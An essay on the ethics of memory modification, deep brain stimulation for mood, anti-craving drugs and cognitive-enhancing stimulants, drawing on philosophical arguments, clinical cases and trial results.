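A person may not be obliged to keep a painful memory, even if the suffering would eventually do them good. In *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness*, Erler (2022) discusses a young scientist who gives a humiliating conference talk. Keeping the memory will drive him to do important work, while erasing it will let him live more comfortably but achieve less. Keeping it would be admirable, but calling erasure wrong seems harsh. Philosophers call choices like erasure here "permissibly suboptimal",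 and Erler thinks this will often be true of erasing ordinary painful memories.

### Authenticity and the life story

Lavazza (2018), in *Memory-Modulation*, retells another objection, about authenticity, that Erler raised in 2011. In the example, two girls, Elisabeth and Sonya, are bullied by classmates at school. Years later the bullies invite both women to parties. Sonya goes happily, but Elisabeth wants an apology first. She envies Sonya's ease, so she takes propranolol. She still remembers what happened but no longer resents it, and she starts to see her old classmates socially although none has apologised. Erler worries that this friendliness is not really hers, because her own convictions required an apology.

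Whether he is right depends on what authenticity means. *A practical approach to the ethical use of memory modulating technologies* (2020) takes three definitions from Erler's work. One is acting on preferences one wholeheartedly identifies with. Elisabeth could meet that definition, since she wanted to be more like Sonya. She could also meet another, which is creating oneself through free choice. She fails only if authenticity means being faithful to a "true self" that existed before she took the drug.

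Lavazza mentions a possible reply, that losing resentment is different from forgiving. Forgiveness involves consciously dealing with the wrong and with the people who did it, and Elisabeth has done neither. The outcome is less of a betrayal because she never declared the matter settled. Even so, Lavazza notes that if being bullied had driven her to campaign against bullying, her commitment might weaken.

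Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, proposes that a person is authentic if she has, and acts on, a life story that is sustainable and well defined. A sustainable story represents her life accurately and coherently enough that she need not keep suppressing or explaining away the facts. A well-defined story makes it reasonably clear what kind of person she is. Leuenberger rejects the idea that authenticity means preserving what is already there, because a cruel person would then have to stay cruel to be authentic. On her account, even a large change of character is compatible with authenticity if the person can fit it intelligibly into her story.

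By this standard, dampening probably leaves Elisabeth authentic, because she still knows what the bullies did and why she resented it. Dampening could even make someone more authentic. Leuenberger gives the example of a woman who thinks of herself as helpful but is too drained by post-traumatic stress disorder to help anyone. Treatment might let her become the helpful person she thinks she is.

The narrative account explains well why facts matter, but it sets a low standard for motives. "I wanted an apology, then I took a pill, and now I don't mind" is an accurate and coherent story. Erler's complaint was that nothing the bullies did gave Elisabeth a reason to stop minding, and a coherent story doesn't give her one. She could meet Leuenberger's conditions, and so still understand herself after the change, without having changed for a good reason.

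### Why dampening, erasing and inserting need different verdicts

Dampening a memory can mean several things. Leuenberger distinguishes weakening the mental picture and the feelings that come with it from removing the sense that the memory is one's own. She thinks the first is unlikely to harm authenticity. A man known as R.B. lost the sense of ownership after an accident. He could picture himself studying with friends, but it felt like something another person had described to him. When he had to relearn to walk, he felt no loss, because it seemed to him that he had never walked before. Leuenberger sees no direct threat to authenticity in losing this sense, though it can be disconcerting. The man who survived the assault asked for less pain, but he might not want a memory that seemed to belong to a stranger, and anyone offering him treatment should find out whether he does.

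Erasing a painful memory also removes the explanation it provided for a person's later choices and concerns. If Elisabeth founded an anti-bullying campaign and then erased her schooldays, she would still care about bullying but would have lost one of her reasons for caring. Her family would still remember those years, and she could no longer correct their version. Zawadzki (2023), in *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, warns that people who change their memories without considering their social lives may lose the ability to construct their own identities. Leuenberger adds that erasing a memory late does more damage than erasing it early, because more decisions have come to depend on it. This conflicts with the Council's advice to wait and see whether the pain becomes bearable. Dampening largely avoids the conflict, because the person keeps the explanation no matter when the treatment takes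 place.

Some critics reply that memories are too unreliable for their loss to matter much. In one study, people described how they had first heard about the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Two and a half years later, their accounts scored an average of 2.95 out of 7 for accuracy. Erler cites another study that found memories of the 11 September 2001 attacks were about 70% accurate after three years. He also points out that people tend to remember the gist of an event better than its details, so a low score does not mean that a memory is probably false; erasure would remove the gist as well.

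Inserting a false memory is harder to defend, because the procedure is meant to create a false belief rather than doing so as a side effect. Leuenberger grants that an invented episode could make a life story more coherent, but it would still conflict with the ideal of knowing oneself, even if no evidence ever exposed it. Erler allows that someone might remember the procedure and so recognise the implanted memory as fiction. But the memory may then not comfort them, and if the method works only when they forget the procedure, they must agree in advance to be deceived.

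Dampening to relieve serious distress therefore needs little justification beyond the person's informed choice. Erasing a memory that explains much of someone's life, even where permissible, is a good choice only if the suffering is severe and there are no gentler alternatives. The case for instilling comforting falsehoods is the weakest, but an assistant could already attempt it with text and altered pictures, while selective erasure in people remains hypothetical.

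### Duties to remember

In *The normativity of memory modification*, Liao and Sandberg (2008) argue that people should be free to modify their own memories if this does not harm others, or themselves in certain ways, and if they have no prima facie duty to keep the memory. Such a duty holds unless something weightier overrides it.

The President's Council on Bioethics discussed the example of Holocaust survivors. It thought that communities must remember such crimes and that the burden falls, perhaps unfairly, on those who suffered them, though nobody should force survivors to bear it. Kolber replies that keeping a memory to honour the dead means something only if the person could have let it go. Lavazza (2015), in *Erasing traumatic memories*, observes that one survivor forgetting would not harm society, but it would be disastrous if all of them forgot. He suggests asking enough survivors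 to volunteer to keep their memories. This is a sensible way to spread the burden, and it shows that a group can have a duty without every member having it.

People who did wrong have a weaker claim to forget it. Leuenberger argues that what we do defines us more than what happens to us, so an offender who erases a crime loses more of the truth about himself than a victim does. According to Erler, Liao and Sandberg suggest that forgetting a crime might make someone less likely to repeat it, because remembering that he did it once may make it easier to do again. The Council feared the opposite, that losing remorse would make the next crime easier, but neither side offers evidence about actual offenders.

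### When the victim is the only witness

Suppose the police have now arrested a suspect, and only the man who was attacked saw his attacker's face. Lavazza compares a victim who forgets instead of testifying to someone who lets a fleeing rapist run past. If many victims chose to forget, more offenders would go free, and others would learn to expect the same. Kolber is more willing to ask for a sacrifice from a bystander than from a victim. A victim might reasonably have to delay treatment for an hour to see a police artist, but it is much less clear that she must delay it until it no longer works.

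How sharply the man's interests conflict with everyone else's depends on when he has the treatment.

| Time of treatment | If he dampens the memory | If he erases it (hypothetical) | Cost of the delay to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now, before giving any account | He should still know the facts, but he may care less about pressing charges or sound strangely calm | The evidence is lost | None |
| After a recorded statement | His account and his original distress are on video, and he can still answer questions in court | The video survives, but nobody can question him about it | Days or weeks, and a painful interview |
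| After testifying | The court hears the untreated memory | The trial is safe, but a retrial might fail | Perhaps years of symptoms |

If he wants his memory dampened, it would be hard to justify making him wait until after he has testified. People with post-traumatic stress disorder avoid reminders of the trauma, and a trial would expose him to many, so treatment might make him more able to appear in court. Guevara and Muñoz list greater cooperation from victims and witnesses among the possible benefits of memory modification. If jurors find his calm suspicious, an expert can explain it, as Kolber suggests.

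There is still a reason to record the man's account first. The President's Council on Bioethics describes an experiment in which Larry Cahill and colleagues gave volunteers propranolol an hour before telling them a distressing story with slides. Two weeks later, the volunteers did not remember the extra detail that people normally retain from an emotional story. The drug acted on a new memory, so the finding is more relevant to a victim treated within hours than to one treated after two years. But giving a statement takes the man little effort and preserves details that he could not recover if he lost them.

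Erasure is different because he also owes something to the suspect, who may be innocent. A defence lawyer might ask about the street lighting, or about a scar the attacker should have had, and a recording won't include answers to questions that nobody thought to ask when it was made. Erler raises the possibility of barring witnesses from erasing memories until they have testified, but doesn't settle the matter. That seems right for a sole witness, provided he can have dampening in the meantime. Kolber's proposals are similarly narrow: lawmakers could extend the offence of obstructing justice, or require doctors to ask some questions before they prescribe.

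### Rights to mental integrity and personal identity

Some scholars want to protect people from such technologies with new human rights, often called neurorights. A right to mental integrity would be meant to keep a person's mind intact. A right to personal identity, which Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno call psychological continuity, would protect people's sense of being the same person over time.

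Guevara and Muñoz object that the debate treats memory as occurring only in the brain. They cite evidence that breathing, gestures, heartbeat and adrenal hormones also affect what people remember. If bodily states help to store and revive memories, a treatment aimed only at the nervous system might create a mismatch between brain and body. They therefore want these rights to protect the whole person, including the body, the environment and the life history. They do not claim that such a mismatch has happened, and their warning depends on a bodily theory of memory being correct. Still, the man might stop picturing the assault but still tense at footsteps behind him, and a trial that counted only intrusive images would not detect that reaction.

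Their account of identity is less convincing. They say that memory modification must be guaranteed not to cause a discontinuity that would destroy essential features of a person's identity, and they count personal growth and redemption among those features. No treatment could guarantee that, and neither could leaving a trauma untreated. They also repeat the confusion that DeGrazia found in older arguments about enhancement, since losing a chance to grow changes only a person's narrative identity.

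It is also unclear what a right to mental integrity would add to existing rights against assault, fraud and treatment without consent. The bioethicists Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel argue that it may be superfluous, and that it could demand too much, since people influence each other's minds all the time. Aas replies in *In defence of mental integrity* that their challenge helps clarify what would justify such a right. In memory modification, the right is most clearly useful against changes that a person never requested, such as the false details that chatbots planted in the eyewitness experiments. It gives little reason to stop the man from choosing dampening. Ienca and Andorno intend the right to include access to psychiatric treatment, so he could even invoke it to support his choice.

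### Secrets kept from the later self

An assistant that helps someone forget may still have a record of what they forgot. Suppose a future treatment could erase a man's memory of an assault. Before the treatment, he tells his assistant to delete everything about the assault and never mention it. Three years later, he finds an old letter from the police and asks the assistant what happened to him. A milder version can already happen if someone deletes a written account of a bad period, forgets the details and later wants them back.

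Deletion is harder than it sounds. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT histories donated by 80 users. They found 2,050 memory entries, which are notes that the system saves for use in later conversations. The system had created 96% of them without an explicit request from the user. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. About 35% of participants had health information in their entries, although OpenAI's policy is not to store it unless the user asks.

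These figures are approximate because the researchers identified users' requests by searching for words such as "remember" and classified the contents with a language model, which agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on personal data. The participants were also regular users with at least 100 conversations each. But the findings show why removing one entry about an assault may not be enough. A note that the man hates walking home after dark could remain, and so could the conversations the system took its notes from. Users can review and delete their entries, but they would first have to recognise which ones hint at the event.

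Another difficulty is that an instruction such as "Never mention the assault" is itself a record of the assault. If the assistant keeps the instruction, someone could find it. If it deletes the instruction too, it may unknowingly raise the subject because of a leftover note. If every trace is gone, the assistant can truthfully answer that it has no record, but it should add that this does not mean nothing happened.

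If a record remains, the assistant could lie, which would protect the man's peace of mind for as long as he believed the lie. But he might then tell a doctor that he had never had a head injury, or ignore a summons to give evidence. If his sister told him the truth, he would have no reason to trust anything else the assistant had said about his past. His request for silence was not consent to be lied to, and he no longer knows that he agreed to anything.

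Declining to answer avoids the lie but reveals that something is hidden. He may then imagine something worse than the truth, such as that he had hurt someone. An assistant could keep the secret by refusing every question about the user's past, but it would then be useless for most of what people want a record for.

Full disclosure respects the person asking, who has a strong claim to know his own history. But it could also undo the treatment's effect in a minute, perhaps late at night when he is alone, and he could not unlearn the answer.

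The remaining option is for the man to set conditions for disclosure before the treatment. If he ever asks, the assistant could tell him that he chose to have a memory removed and that he was the victim of a crime, not the offender. Leuenberger gives a reason to tell him at least this much: someone who knows that he changed his memory can make sense of the gaps, even if he cannot fill them. The assistant could offer the details the next day if he still wanted them, or immediately if a doctor or a court needed them. But a record has to survive, and somebody else might read it. The man also has to set the terms without knowing why he might later ask, and a day's delay that seemed prudent beforehand could turn out to be cruel.

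Even so, conditional disclosure is better than the alternatives, because it spares him both the lie and the sudden shock. If he insists on complete silence instead, the assistant can honestly provide it only by deleting everything, including the instruction. It should first warn him that it will never be able to give him the answer, and that other people may still tell him.

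## Changing mood and motivation

Propranolol and Tetris each target one memory. Deep brain stimulation can change a person's whole mood, sometimes within seconds, and a doctor can turn the effect up or down afterwards. A patient who asks for more stimulation does so while it is already affecting his mood.

### How the device works

Wires under the skin connect the implanted electrodes to a battery-powered stimulator below the collarbone, which sends short electrical pulses to several metal contacts on each electrode. Doctors program the stimulator from outside the body. They choose which contacts carry the current, and therefore where it enters the brain. They also set the strength (amplitude, in volts or milliamps) and length of each pulse, and the number of pulses per second. Stronger pulses affect tissue further from the contact. For movement disorders, doctors typically use 2 to 4 volts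 and 130 to 185 pulses per second.

None of these settings corresponds to an emotion, so doctors look for the right combination by trial and error. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 2003 operation by neurologist Helen Mayberg and surgeon Andres Lozano on a woman with severe depression that no treatment had helped. At the lowest contact, even 9 volts had no effect. At the next contact, half a millimetre higher, 6 volts gave her a sudden calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when the team switched off the current.

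Some effects may last longer. *A Brain 'Pacemaker' Could Be in Your Future* (Prada, 2026) reports a study in which monkeys developed more of the fatty coating around nerve fibres in mood-related circuits after stimulation. If the same happens in people, switching a device off may not return the brain to its earlier state.

Most stimulators are open-loop. They deliver the doctor's settings continuously, whatever state the patient is in. Adaptive, or closed-loop, systems compare a brain signal with a reference value and adjust the current when the two differ by more than a set amount, much as a thermostat controls heating. US and European regulators approved Medtronic's adaptive system in 2025, but only for Parkinson's disease, according to Parkinson's News Today's *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology*.

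For depression, researchers first have to find a signal that tracks mood. Krystal, Chang and colleagues describe their method at the University of California, San Francisco in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*. They place ten temporary electrodes in a patient's brain for a ten-day hospital stay, stimulate different sites, and look for activity that increases when the depression worsens and returns to normal with stimulation. They then implant a permanent device that stimulates only when this activity is high.

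Such signals are imperfect guides to mood. In *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded slow rhythms from a small brain region involved in fear. Among ten patients, stronger rhythms were modestly correlated with worse depression scores (0.42). A device could therefore hold that signal steady while the patient's mood still varied considerably. Somebody would also have to choose the reference value, and so decide how much sadness the device should treat as a symptom.

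### Evidence in depression

Deep brain stimulation for depression is still experimental. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) noted that no regulator had approved it. The US regulator still had not approved it in November 2026, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA researchers may be able to treat depression by stimulating the brain* (2026).

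The results look very different when a trial includes a sham group, whose members have the device implanted but receive no current. Krystal and colleagues summarise the two largest sham-controlled trials. In one, with 29 patients, 20% responded to active stimulation and 14% to sham. In the other, with 90 patients, 20% responded to active stimulation and 17% to sham, and the researchers stopped that trial halfway because success looked unlikely.

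Results are much more encouraging in longer studies where the stimulation is on and everyone knows it. *Revisiting Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression* (de Quevedo, 2025) summarises a pooled analysis of 172 patients, most of whom had been depressed for nearly a decade. After two years, 55% had responded and almost 40% were in remission. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depressive Disorder* (Manocchio, 2026) combined 25 trials and found average improvements of 2.77 standard deviations after six to nine months and 3.87 after more than two years. These effects are very large, but the studies compare patients with their own condition before surgery, when they were most ill, and some might have improved anyway.

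Defenders of the treatment argue that it works slowly, so a blinded phase of a few months ends too early to show the benefit. That is plausible, but hope, close medical attention and the natural course of the illness could also produce slow improvement. Only a longer comparison with sham treatment can separate these explanations. Researchers are now attempting one in TRANSCEND, a trial with about 100 adults across the United States. All participants receive the implant, but Daily Bruin reports that the researchers turn on only half the devices.

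Miao's claim that closed-loop systems have demonstrably outperformed open-loop ones is premature for depression. The Zhejiang University team's trial had no control group, and its most persuasive evidence comes from one 30-year-old woman who had been depressed for about eight years. According to Inside BCI, she improved within a week, her symptoms changed markedly when the team switched the device off, and they eased when the team switched it back on. This makes it more likely that the current was helping her, although the team did not report hiding from her whether the device was on.

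### The patient who asked to be happier

In 2012 Matthis Synofzik, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins published "How Happy Is Too Happy?", an article about a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had helped him. When he came in for a new battery, Synofzik tried a range of settings and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety from 1 to 10. Nautilus published his answers.

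| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts, which left him roughly normal on both measures. The next day, before going home, he asked Synofzik to raise the voltage. He felt fine, but he wanted to be "a little happier" over the coming weeks.

Synofzik refused. He told the patient that people need room for their mood to move in both directions, so that they can enjoy good events. The man accepted this and went home with the device set to 3 volts. He later stopped coming to his check-ups, and his doctors lost track of him.

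In their article, the three clinicians argued that doctors have no duty to raise the stimulation above a therapeutic setting because a patient wants it, just as patients do not choose the settings of a heart pacemaker. They did not think using stimulation to become happier was wrong in itself. They objected that nobody had shown it would benefit people, that a small increase could turn a healthy good mood into mania, and that it was expensive. The system cost about $20,000, and the operation and hospital care cost another $50,000 to $100,000.

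The pacemaker comparison is weak, as Nautilus points out, because people know their own moods much better than their heart rhythms. The patient was the best judge of how 4 volts felt, but he had felt it only briefly, so he knew little about how a month of it would affect his spending, his work or his patience with other people. People becoming manic often fail to notice that anything is wrong. This justifies refusing to send him home at 4 volts, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a small supervised increase, which was closer to what he had asked for.

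His preference for 3.5 or 4 volts might also have changed once he got it.

### When each increase raises the next request

Suppose a patient's device is set to 3 volts and cannot exceed 5, and at every setting he wants half a volt more. If his doctor agrees each time, he reaches the limit after four requests. He may not have wanted 5 volts when he was at 3, and he would have reached it only through a series of choices, each made in a different state of mind.

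| Rule | Where he ends up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grant every request | 5 volts, after four requests | The device's limit decides the outcome |
| Set a cap of 4 volts | 4 volts, after two requests, still wanting 4.5 | The cap becomes his normal setting |
| Hold his mood at a fixed target | Whatever setting produces that mood | Somebody must choose the target and measure his mood reliably |
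| Consider requests only at the original 3 volts | 3.5 volts, because at 3 volts that is always what he wants | He has to go back down before he can ask again |

The result depends on how strongly the current setting affects what he wants. Suppose he wants a setting *w* = *a* + *bs*, where *s* is his current setting and *b* measures this feedback. If *b* is 0 and *a* is 3.5, he wants 3.5 volts whatever his current setting, and will be content when he gets it. If *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 2, he asks for 3.5, then 3.75, and eventually settles at 4, since repeated requests converge on *a*/(1 − *b*) when *b* is between 0 and 1. If *b* is 1 and *a* is 0.5, he keeps asking for more until he reaches the limit. His first request is for 3.5 volts in all three cases, so a doctor who hears only that request cannot tell whether 3.5 volts will satisfy him.

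The German patient probably did not fit the worst case, since he found 5 volts too much. But he tried that setting only briefly in a clinic, and someone who had spent months at 4.5 volts might find 5 less overwhelming.

Mayberg expects stimulation of the reward system to produce patients who "demand more and more current". Schlaepfer, who has treated depression by stimulating another part of that system, disagrees. He told Nautilus that he had never seen even mild mania in those patients, and the worst effect of too much current was a tingling like the one from too much coffee. The effect may therefore depend on where the electrode is.

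In a case from 1986, doctors gave an American woman with chronic pain an electrode in the thalamus and a control that let her adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and spent whole days on it, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Russell Portenoy and colleagues, who published the case, wrote that she sometimes begged her relatives to keep the control from her and then demanded it back. One case cannot establish how common this is, but it shows that a request for more current may be poor evidence that more would make someone happier. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes wanting a thing from enjoying it, and stimulation might increase the wanting without the enjoyment.

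Patients can also want more current for ordinary reasons, such as pain relief. Maslen, Cheeran and colleagues (2017), in *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments*, describe people who developed seizures after receiving stimulation for severe pain. One patient turned up his own device or resisted turning it down because he could not bear the pain, and another could not tolerate a lower setting. Both developed epilepsy caused by the stimulation, and one kept having seizures with the device off. Nothing suggests that the current had created their wish for relief. A cap on the current would still have protected them, because their seizures grew worse while it stayed high.

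Another advantage of a cap is that it doesn't require measuring mood. A fixed target adapts better to an illness that comes and goes, but it needs a cap as well. If the brain gets used to the current, a closed-loop system will keep increasing it to produce the same mood, and can reach the limit even if the patient never asks for more.

Considering requests only at the original setting addresses the feedback most directly, because the person always judges from the same state. This rule would not have stopped the German patient, who made his request at 3 volts but remembered how 4 volts had felt. A memory of euphoria can influence a choice long after the stimulation has ended. Like a requirement that patients consent with stimulation off, the rule also assumes that the original state is the better one to judge from. That may be false for someone whose illness returns within hours of stopping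 stimulation.

An assistant that granted such requests one by one is still hypothetical, but people can already get into a milder loop in conversation. Someone with obsessive doubts who asks an assistant whether she locked the door may feel better for a few minutes and then need to ask again. Reassuring her every time can strengthen the habit of asking.

### Drugs that weaken a craving

A prescription drug can change a motive without brain surgery. Semaglutide, which doctors prescribe for diabetes and obesity, imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. It reduces appetite partly by acting on the brain, and many users say they think about food less.

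Christian Hendershot and colleagues tested whether semaglutide weakens the desire for alcohol in a randomised trial published in 2025. They gave 48 adults with alcohol use disorder, none of whom was seeking treatment, weekly injections of the drug or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide reported less craving, drank less when offered alcohol in a laboratory, and had fewer drinks on the days when they drank. But they drank on about as many days as the placebo group.

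An earlier, longer trial was less encouraging. In 2022 Mette Klausen and colleagues reported on 127 patients who took either exenatide, an older drug of the same type, or a placebo for 26 weeks alongside talking therapy. Heavy drinking fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The drug seemed to help patients with obesity, but this result came only from an exploratory analysis of a small subgroup.

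The evidence supports a modest effect on craving in some people. Even so, a weaker craving is easier to judge than a rise in mood. A woman who wants to drink less can count her drinks, and a weaker craving gives her no obvious reason to ask for a higher dose. Semaglutide leaves the body over several weeks, so she can stop taking it and compare. An unintended loss of interest in food, company or work would be harder to detect. Both trials concentrated on drinking, so they provide little evidence about such a loss.

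### Whether stimulation changes personality

Some patients and families describe changes much larger than a better mood. A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder, called Mr B. in the literature, developed a passion for Johnny Cash after he began deep brain stimulation. He bought all the records and felt more confident when he listened to them. When the device was off, he lost interest. A painter lost all desire to paint. Some people with Parkinson's disease have developed sexual urges they could not control.

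Many ethicists have treated such stories as evidence that stimulation can change personality or identity. In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen searched more than 1,500 articles and found that theoretical discussion had grown quickly while first-hand studies remained scarce. Much of the discussion relied on single cases and other people's theories. They concluded that ethicists had created a speculative bubble, but still thought the changes patients reported deserved concern.

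The direct studies are small. Eight of the 17 Parkinson's patients Gilbert and colleagues interviewed said they saw themselves differently after surgery. With so few people, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues found that 66% of 29 Parkinson's patients felt unfamiliar to themselves. We can't tell from either figure how much the stimulation contributed. Parkinson's disease itself can alter mood and motivation, doctors often change patients' drugs after surgery, and someone who can suddenly walk well again may feel strange because his life has changed.

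Self-reports create another difficulty, because the change may also have altered the person's judgment of it. A patient might take his new impulsiveness for recovered confidence. Relatives can notice what he misses, but they may also dislike a recovery that makes him less dependent on them. Doctors can be misled too. One woman with Parkinson's disease made sexual demands on family members for five years, yet seemed entirely composed whenever doctors assessed her.

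Better studies would assess people before surgery, interview relatives separately, and compare periods with the current on and off without telling anyone which was which. Mr B.'s case comes closest to that last comparison, since his taste in music depended on whether the device was on. This is good evidence that stimulation altered him, but one case cannot show how often this happens to other patients.

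Pugh, in *Clarifying the normative significance of apparent personality changes following deep brain stimulation*, suggests that part of the dispute is about words. Writers use "personality", "identity", "authenticity", "autonomy", "agency" and "self" almost interchangeably, so when they disagree about whether stimulation changes these, they have different things in mind. Pugh proposes working out what each side means and how that relates to more basic concerns such as well-being and autonomy.

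Mr B.'s love of Johnny Cash was a striking change that apparently did him good. The painter's loss may look smaller from outside, but she lost something that mattered to her and that she had not chosen to give up. Uncontrollable urges threaten a person's autonomy and relationships. Calling any of these a change of "identity" adds little to the reasons for concern.

Pugh's approach leaves a hard case unresolved. Suppose the painter had stopped painting but felt perfectly content. If well-being is satisfaction with one's life, she has lost nothing. If it includes doing things that are worth doing, or that she valued for decades, she may have lost a great deal without minding. Better personality tests could show that she had changed, but they couldn't settle which view of well-being is right.

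### Cravings, illness and apt emotions

A doctor cannot remove only the bad feelings by raising the voltage. At 4 volts, the German patient had no anxiety at all, not even anxiety he might have needed. So it matters what kind of feeling a person wants to lose.

An unwanted craving conflicts with the person's other aims. A drinker who would rather not want alcohol still cares about her health and her children, and weakening the craving helps her act on those concerns. She should be sure that the wish to lose it is her own, but she gives up little by losing it.

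Illness affects mood more broadly. A severely depressed man may feel nothing when his daughter is born. Mayberg says her treatment brings patients from minus 10 to 0, after which they have to make something of their lives themselves. Schlaepfer thinks the central symptom of depression is the inability to feel pleasure, so he is more willing to stimulate reward circuits. On either view, successful treatment should leave the patient able to feel happy about good news and sad about bad news, an ability that permanent bliss would impair almost as badly as depression does.

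An emotion is apt when it fits what has happened. A driver who injured a cyclist while looking at his phone has reason to feel guilty, and a widower has reason to grieve. The driver's guilt reflects an accurate view of the accident, and removing it might also remove his motive to apologise or to put the phone away next time. Grief rarely requires making amends, but it is part of how the widower continues to value his wife, and he might not want to stop missing her.

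Even so, people need not bear fitting emotions at full strength. Guilt can be fitting and still be so severe that the driver cannot work or face the cyclist. Grief can develop into an illness, and psychiatrists now diagnose prolonged grief disorder in some adults whose intense grief lasts more than a year. Easing such feelings enough for someone to function is different from removing them. The widower could reasonably want to sleep and look after his children while still missing his wife.

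An assistant can already talk someone out of an apt emotion, without an implant. If the driver says he feels terrible, the assistant can reassure him that accidents happen and that he should forgive himself. He may feel better within minutes, before he has thought about what he owes the cyclist.

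## Improving memory, attention and reasoning

The main evidence that someone's mood has improved is their own report. Researchers can also test whether a drug has sharpened someone's thinking, and the results are often less impressive than people expect.

### What stimulants do for healthy adults

People who want a "smart drug" mostly turn to three prescription stimulants. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), modafinil for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, and dextroamphetamine for both. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies in which healthy, rested adults took cognitive tests after a dose of one of these drugs or a placebo. The effects below are in standard deviations.

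| Drug | Average effect | Clearest benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back automatic responses (0.27) |
| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating information held in mind (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | None detected | None |

An effect of 0.21 would move a person at the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.12 would move them to about the 55th. Roberts and colleagues could not get the figures they needed from more than 20 other papers, so these small averages are uncertain.

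Most of the tests measured one simple ability at a time. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave participants the harder task of packing the most valuable set of items into a knapsack with a weight limit. Suppose the knapsack holds 10 kilograms. One item weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $66, while two others each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth $50. The first item has the highest value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for the others, which together are worth $100. With more items, the number of combinations soon becomes too large to check, so people need a systematic approach.

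Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attempted these problems in four sessions at least a week apart. They took a different drug or a placebo each time, without knowing which. On methylphenidate they spent about 29 seconds longer on each problem, and on dextroamphetamine about 19 seconds longer. They also moved items in or out of the knapsack six or seven more times. Modafinil had smaller, non-significant effects on both measures. But none of the drugs significantly changed how often participants found the best answer, which was about half the time, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly on the drugs.

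Bowman and colleagues also found that participants gained less value per move on all three drugs than on the placebo. This is partly because they made more moves but ended up with much the same knapsack. But the first full knapsack they tried also had fewer items in common with the best one, which suggests a more haphazard approach. Those who gained more per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs. The drugs seem to have made participants try harder without making them think better, though a single dose in 40 people can't show what months of use would do to someone's work.

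Brain scans support this. In *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025) compared 337 children who had taken a stimulant on the morning of a scan with more than 5,000 who had not. They then scanned five healthy adults on and off methylphenidate. In both groups, the drugs changed connections in networks involved in arousal and reward, and the pattern in the children resembled the effect of longer sleep. Stimulants were associated with better grades and test scores only in children who had ADHD or slept too little. The study did not randomly assign children to take stimulants, so other differences between them could explain part of this result.

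Kay and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which strong performers did no better, or did worse, on stimulants but thought they had improved. So a well-rested student who feels sharper after taking a friend's pill has little reason to trust that feeling.

### Stimulating the brain when memory is about to fail

A stimulant acts on the whole brain for hours, but a team led by psychologist Michael Kahana at the University of Pennsylvania has tried to help memory only at moments when it is failing. Penn Today's *A 'breakthrough' to restore memory* (2026) traces the idea to a hospital visit in the late 1990s, when Kahana saw epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. The electrodes helped surgeons plan operations, but the hospital deleted most of the recordings every night because it had nowhere to store them.

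Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, describe how the system worked in 25 such patients:

1. The patient studied a list of 12 nouns, did some arithmetic as a distraction, and then recalled as many of the words as possible. The electrodes recorded brain activity during at least three sessions of this task.
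2. A machine-learning program compared the activity during words the patient later remembered with the activity during words they forgot. It learned a separate pattern for each patient.
3. In a new session, the program estimated the chance that the patient would remember each word while they were still studying it.
4. If the estimate was below 50%, the system stimulated the brain for half a second. On comparison lists it made the same estimates but delivered no current.

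Given one word that a patient later remembered and one that they forgot, the program rated the remembered word higher 61% of the time, modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the chance of recall by a relative 15%, so someone who would otherwise remember 26 words out of 100 would remember about 30. Stimulating other areas did not improve recall.

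The effect of brain stimulation on memory also depends on timing. In Penn Almanac's *Brain stimulation restores memory during lapses*, Kahana explains that current delivered while memory is working well makes it worse. Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, analysed data from 50 epilepsy patients and found that recall improved by 12.4% when stimulation came at predicted lapses, but did not reliably improve when it came at random times.

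The same analysis gives the best available clue about healthy users, though all the patients had epilepsy severe enough to need electrodes in their brains. Patients with poor memories improved by 21.5%, while those with better memories improved by only 2.8%, which could easily be due to chance. Some of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because a patient who happened to do badly on the unstimulated lists would seem to improve on the others. But the researchers saw no such pattern with random stimulation, so the artefact is unlikely to explain all of it. The results suggest that stimulation might help people with memory loss, but they give little reason to expect that it would help a healthy person remember more.

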